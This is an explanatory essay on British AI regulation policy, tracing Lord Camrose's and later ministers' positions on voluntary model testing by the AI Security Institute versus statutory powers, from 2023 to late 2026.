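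In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new duties included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which is hard to reconcile with Camrose's hope of harmonising national regimes. But it continued to test models, and in May 2026 one company signed agreements with both institutes on the same day, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026).

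In December 2025 the network also changed its name, to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its co-ordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. The word "safety" was now gone from the names of the British institute, the American one and the network. All ten founders, including the US, were still members when the network met in Seoul in 2026. By then they had completed their first guidance on good practice, more than two years after the UK-US memorandum. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for outside evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

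### Camrose's question from the opposition benches

Camrose, by then in opposition, returned to the subject on 26 January 2026 in a Lords exchange on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that regulation of such AI "is going to have to be global" because anyone can do AI research almost anywhere (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*). He asked whether the UK was taking full advantage of its "considerable convening power", and whether recent political uncertainty might weaken it.

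Camrose started from the same premise as in October 2023 but reached a different conclusion. As a minister he had wanted national rules that worked together, and he now thought that at least one kind of AI would need global regulation. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the Labour government, told him he had made an extremely important point. As evidence that the UK was using its influence, she cited a series of trade deals and its role as the network's co-ordinator. The co-ordinating role was more relevant, but it involved work on how to measure AI, which is very different from persuading governments to regulate it.

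That September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. That aim is understandable, but the request showed how little the partnerships protected the institute, because a company willing to co-operate with it could come under pressure from its own government not to.

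The administration reversed its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Access had returned after 17 days, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, concluded that the institute could no longer take access for granted. They were more hopeful about its wider influence, since ten other countries had set up similar bodies, often with British help, and several national institutes used Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. The UK had to rely on American goodwill in September because it was not one of the two AI superpowers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought it could act as an honest broker for the same reason.

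Two days after the Telegraph's report, the UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) includes plans to work on common security standards and to share sensitive information through Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand. It also includes plans to explore staff exchanges, as the American memorandum did two and a half years earlier.

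Burnham has since tried to use the convening power that Camrose asked about. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He has also promised to put AI at the centre of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027.

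## Could the institute work without statutory powers?

Peers usually asked Camrose when the government would legislate on AI, without saying what the law should do. At least three proposals lay behind the question:

- powers for the institute, such as a right to demand a model before release or to delay its launch
- binding duties on developers, for example to test their models and report the results
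- a legal duty on existing regulators to have regard to the White Paper's principles, such as safety, transparency and fairness.

A government could adopt any of these without the others. Even if the law required developers to test their own models, the institute's staff might never see one. Camrose talked a good deal about regulators and developers but much less about powers for the institute, although its work depended on companies' consent.

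### What Camrose said in late 2023

On 24 October Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that sandwich shops face more regulations than AI companies. Camrose replied that nobody yet understood AI well enough to regulate "in a way that is not premature", as Parallel Parliament records. He said early rules could burden businesses needlessly or fail to cover dangers that no one had yet identified.

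That was an argument against binding duties on developers. Yet minutes later he called for the companies' White House agreement to be codified, which would have created such duties. He may have been speaking loosely. But if the companies' promises were clear enough to put into law, at least that much regulation was not premature.

Camrose's prepared answer on 14 November set two conditions for legislating on AI: evidence of substantial risks, and a finding that non-statutory measures would not work. He added that the government was "by no means anti legislation" and opposed only laws made before it understood the technology. Clement-Jones asked whether he was embarrassed that ministers seemed to care more about regulating London's pedicabs than AI. Camrose said he was not. In Parallel Parliament's record, he quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that regulating AI now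 would be like regulating commercial air travel in 1925.

LeCun's comparison with aviation in 1925 weakens his case, because Britain was already regulating commercial air travel by then. Nobody could have written sensible rules for jet airliners at the time, but governments could license pilots, inspect aircraft and revise the rules as aircraft changed. LeCun's warning against detailed standards for future models is fair, but it is a poor reason to deny state testers the right to examine models that companies have already built.

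The Bishop of Leeds pressed Camrose harder at a hearing on 28 November, asking whether he would support mandatory safety tests for high-risk models (Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee, *Large language models*, 2023). Camrose said the government had "no philosophical objection" to legislation based on evidence, but that for frontier AI the evidence did not yet exist anywhere. He suspected that binding requirements would inevitably come "on both the regulators and the regulated", but gave no timeline. He thus accepted two of the three proposals in principle, leaving out powers for the institute.

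The bishop then asked what powers regulators had to make a business take part in tests before release. Camrose, who said he was speculating slightly, replied that it depended on the context, since what was permissible in a police force might not be in a marketing organisation. His answer concerned how customers use AI. Before release, a frontier model has no customers and belongs to no particular sector, so it was unclear which regulator could demand to see it.

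Finally, the bishop asked what sanction a business would face if it declined to do what the government suggested. Camrose said that if the business was breaking an existing rule, existing sanctions would apply. If not, its refusal would be "a piece of evidence" that the government needed to regulate, and quickly. The voluntary scheme was therefore backed by the threat of a future law.

His official Lizzie Greenhalgh gave a more practical defence. She said officials could "do things right now, today" without waiting for a statute, and the institute could "crack on". She was right, as the institute was testing models within months. Her point supports starting voluntary work immediately, but ministers could have introduced a bill at the same time.

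On 4 December Lord Browne asked for a timescale for legislation and said the government's policy "may generously be described as masterly inactivity". Camrose gave no timescale. According to Hansard, he said he would regret any description of British AI regulation as non-existent, that all regulators could act on AI and were doing so, and that he knew of no country that was ahead.

Camrose's department later undermined this reliance on existing regulators. In April 2024 Donelan told the Lords committee that, according to initial findings, existing laws and powers could make it hard to hold AI developers to account for some of the risks their models create. Businesses that used the models might instead be "on the hook" for risks they could neither fully understand nor reduce.

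### Binding measures, but not yet

The Lords committee had called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models in its February 2024 report. It warned that voluntary commitments left the government unable to respond if dangerous capabilities emerged suddenly. The committee thought a catastrophe, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, was unlikely within three years, but it would not rule one out. It also noted that there were no agreed warning signs.

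The committee also thought it too early for an Act aimed solely at large language models, and Donelan was happy to agree. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's support for mandatory tests, because only a law can make a test mandatory. The committee most likely wanted the tests developed first and required later, since it gave immediate priority to accredited standards and common auditing methods.

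The government's response to the White Paper consultation, published that same month, made a case for targeted binding measures on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. This was a real change from March 2023. By April Donelan was telling the committee that "some binding measures will ultimately be required". She also acknowledged that, because competition between companies was intense, the government had to watch closely whether they complied with voluntary measures.

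Ministers were vague about the measures. After Camrose referred to them in a written answer on 10 April, a peer asked what they were. The reply, republished from UK Parliament, named principles the measures would serve, including safety, transparency and accountability, but no specific measures. It promised an update by the end of the year. On 1 May Camrose wrote that all countries would eventually need to legislate, but that the government would not rush to do so before it had "a mature understanding of risk".

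Critics thought this would take too long. In a statement on the consultation response, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) credited the government with building expertise in the AI Safety Institute and elsewhere. But Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, called the approach "all eyes, no hands" because ministers could watch for risks but had not given themselves the powers to prevent them, or even to react well afterwards. He expected legislation to take a year or more, and noted that ChatGPT had become the most quickly adopted digital product in history in a similar time. He did not want ministers to wait until companies stopped co-operating, or until there was a scandal like the Post Office's, in which faulty software led to hundreds of wrongful convictions.

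Birtwistle went too far in saying that only legally binding rules would make developers comply, since some companies shared models without being legally required to. But his case does not depend on that claim, because even if most companies keep their word, the government still needs a way to deal with one that does not.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes tried to force the issue with a private member's bill, which the Lords debated on 22 March 2024. His bill would have:

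- created an AI authority to look for gaps between regulators
- put the White Paper's principles into law
- made organisations that use AI give someone responsibility for its safe use
- required developers to report the data and intellectual property they trained on.

Ministers could have added offences and fines. According to Hansard, Holmes asked what the government would know in 12 months that it did not already know. He was mainly concerned about people already affected by AI, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system, and he proposed no new powers for the institute when he presented the bill.

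Baroness Stowell could not support Holmes's bill because she disagreed with having an AI authority and feared that extensive rules would entrench the largest firms. But she still wanted proper safety tests for the riskiest models, beyond voluntary testing.

In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2024), Camrose replied that a team within DSIT could co-ordinate the regulators for now, and that it was too soon to require responsible officers even for the most capable systems. He expected to introduce a legal duty on regulators after a trial period without one, and accepted that developers of the most capable models might also need binding measures. He argued that legislating too soon could produce measures that were ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date.

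This argument works better against detailed rules for developers than against the duty on regulators, which would only have made them consider principles the government had chosen. Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, had asked Donelan in December how a one-clause bill could stifle innovation (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). She replied that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on just that aspect of AI, but did not say what harm it would do.

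At the bill's final Lords stage on 10 May, Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, complained that the government had lost momentum. Camrose pointed to the coming Seoul summit and spoke of "a real advantage to waiting for the right moment". The bill went no further before the general election. The Conservatives lost, so they were no longer in government to give the update promised for the end of the year.

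### Would a refusal have led to a law?

For Camrose's threat to work, the government had to notice a refusal and then pass a law in time. The institute's staff would know if a company refused outright, but a company could also give late or shallow access, or keep negotiating until it had released the model. Without an agreed minimum for access, it would be hard to call any of these a refusal.

Parliament and the public would find it harder still to notice, because Narayan would not say which models the institute had seen. The closest thing to a real test came in March 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without giving the institute prior access. No law followed. Labour was in power by then, so this does not show what Camrose would have done, but it gives little reason to think that companies risked legislation by withholding access.

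The time needed to pass a law was also a problem for Camrose. On 13 December 2023 Donelan told Clark's committee that legislation took about a year on average, while the next set of models was due within six months. "We did not really have a year," she said. She meant this as a defence of the voluntary route, and it is a good one for the models that were about to appear. But the delay also weakens the threat of legislation. If a company refused to share a model and ministers introduced a bill the same day, the model would probably be on sale long before the bill became law, and its successor might be too.

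Parliament can move much faster when it has to. In April 2025 it passed an Act in a single day that let ministers direct steel companies. Companies might also co-operate now to avoid a harsh law in two years' time, so the threat of legislation could still influence them. But an emergency law on AI would be the kind of hasty legislation that Camrose had warned against.

When a company refuses the institute access to a model, the government learns something about the company but almost nothing about the model, because the institute has not tested it. Camrose wanted evidence of substantial risk before he would legislate, and a company could withhold that evidence by refusing access.

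Parliament could have got round this by passing a reserve power in advance, allowing ministers to demand access if a company refused. The law would not have needed to predict what future models could do. Neither Camrose nor Donelan explained in these exchanges why such a law would be premature. But companies might have stopped volunteering anything beyond the legal minimum, and American firms could have kept some models out of Britain. A power to block a launch would be a much bigger step, because it would turn the testers into regulators and someone would have to decide how much risk was acceptable.

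### Labour in office

Labour had promised to do more. In November 2023 Lord Bassam told Camrose that a Labour government would swiftly put checks on firms developing frontier AI. In the March 2024 debate Baroness Twycross said Labour would require safety reports from those firms, and in May Lord Leong promised that Labour would "urgently introduce binding regulation". In November 2024 Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an independent body at arm's length from ministers.

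A year later the bill had not appeared, and Labour ministers were giving answers similar to Camrose's. On 17 November 2025 Baroness Lloyd told peers that the institute existed to give the government evidence about emerging risks (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). In a written answer the following February, she gave perhaps the best evidence for the voluntary approach when she said that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. The companies provided this benefit without any legal duty to do so. Her evidence would be more persuasive if she had also said how many vulnerabilities they had left unfixed.

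In a Lords exchange on 16 June, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026), a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, but that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models and did not dispute the rest of the account. She said that the government had advised companies on their defences and that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks.

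The exchange shows a gap in Camrose's position. He had said what would follow if a company refused to co-operate, but Anthropic had co-operated, received the findings and then made its own decision, as the institute's founding terms allowed. The exchange does not establish that Anthropic was reckless, since testers have found ways round the safeguards of many models and neither speaker said what Anthropic had fixed before the launch.

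The American government did intervene, and another peer said it had used existing laws. It had reportedly given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, and by the time of the exchange both models were unavailable worldwide. This was a poor example of careful regulation, but the government could act within hours because it already had the legal power. The British minister could say only that her government was in touch with the American one.

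Pressure for a British law grew over the summer. On 16 July a peer pointed out that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it, and the minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to" (*Artificial Intelligence: Legislation*, 2026). By September peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

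On 12 October Narayan, now attending cabinet as AI minister, compared the institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he says that earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, and concludes that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the comparison also supports giving the institute statutory powers, because the 1833 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills. Narayan instead had to urge companies not to release a system whose risks they could not control. He also promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

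This time a proposal followed within days. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with consultation and secondary legislation to come later, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) wrote in an opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that did not comply. It could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company or data centre used the developer's model. The amendment would therefore combine state powers with duties on developers, though it treated frontier AI as a matter of securing essential services.

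Smith objected that Britain depends on foreign models and that regulation could slow their arrival. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. A testing law could plausibly cause delays, but the UK figure is weak evidence of its effect, because the UK had no such law at the time.

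The amendment did not settle whether the institute could work without statutory powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) was published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party body. It identified ten gaps in the British approach, including no statutory powers of access to models, no "power to stop", and no requirement for safety evidence before release.

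### What Camrose asked for in opposition

Camrose had returned to the subject on 8 January 2026, when Lord Fairfax, a fellow Conservative, asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. Hansard's *AI Systems* (2026) has his full speech. Speaking for the opposition front bench, he listed three requirements:

- an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for many different kinds of highly capable AI
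- better global co-ordination, because national approaches alone would not work
- a clearer idea of how to align AI with human goals, including what rules that would require and how to enforce them.

He thought the institute was well placed to "drive that thinking forward globally". He did not ask for it to have any powers, and he proposed no specific duties for developers.

Camrose's tone had changed more than his policy. He now said AI was moving faster than anyone had expected, and spoke of countries and companies with stronger incentives to hurry than to be safe. Those incentives are a reason to doubt voluntary commitments, yet in 2023 he had given an assurance that the companies were working with the government in a spirit of openness. He had once wanted more evidence before legislating. Now he wanted a shared definition, because he thought regulation would otherwise "always lag behind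 capability". A law on frontier models does not need a shared definition, since it could use a computing threshold, as Biden's order did.
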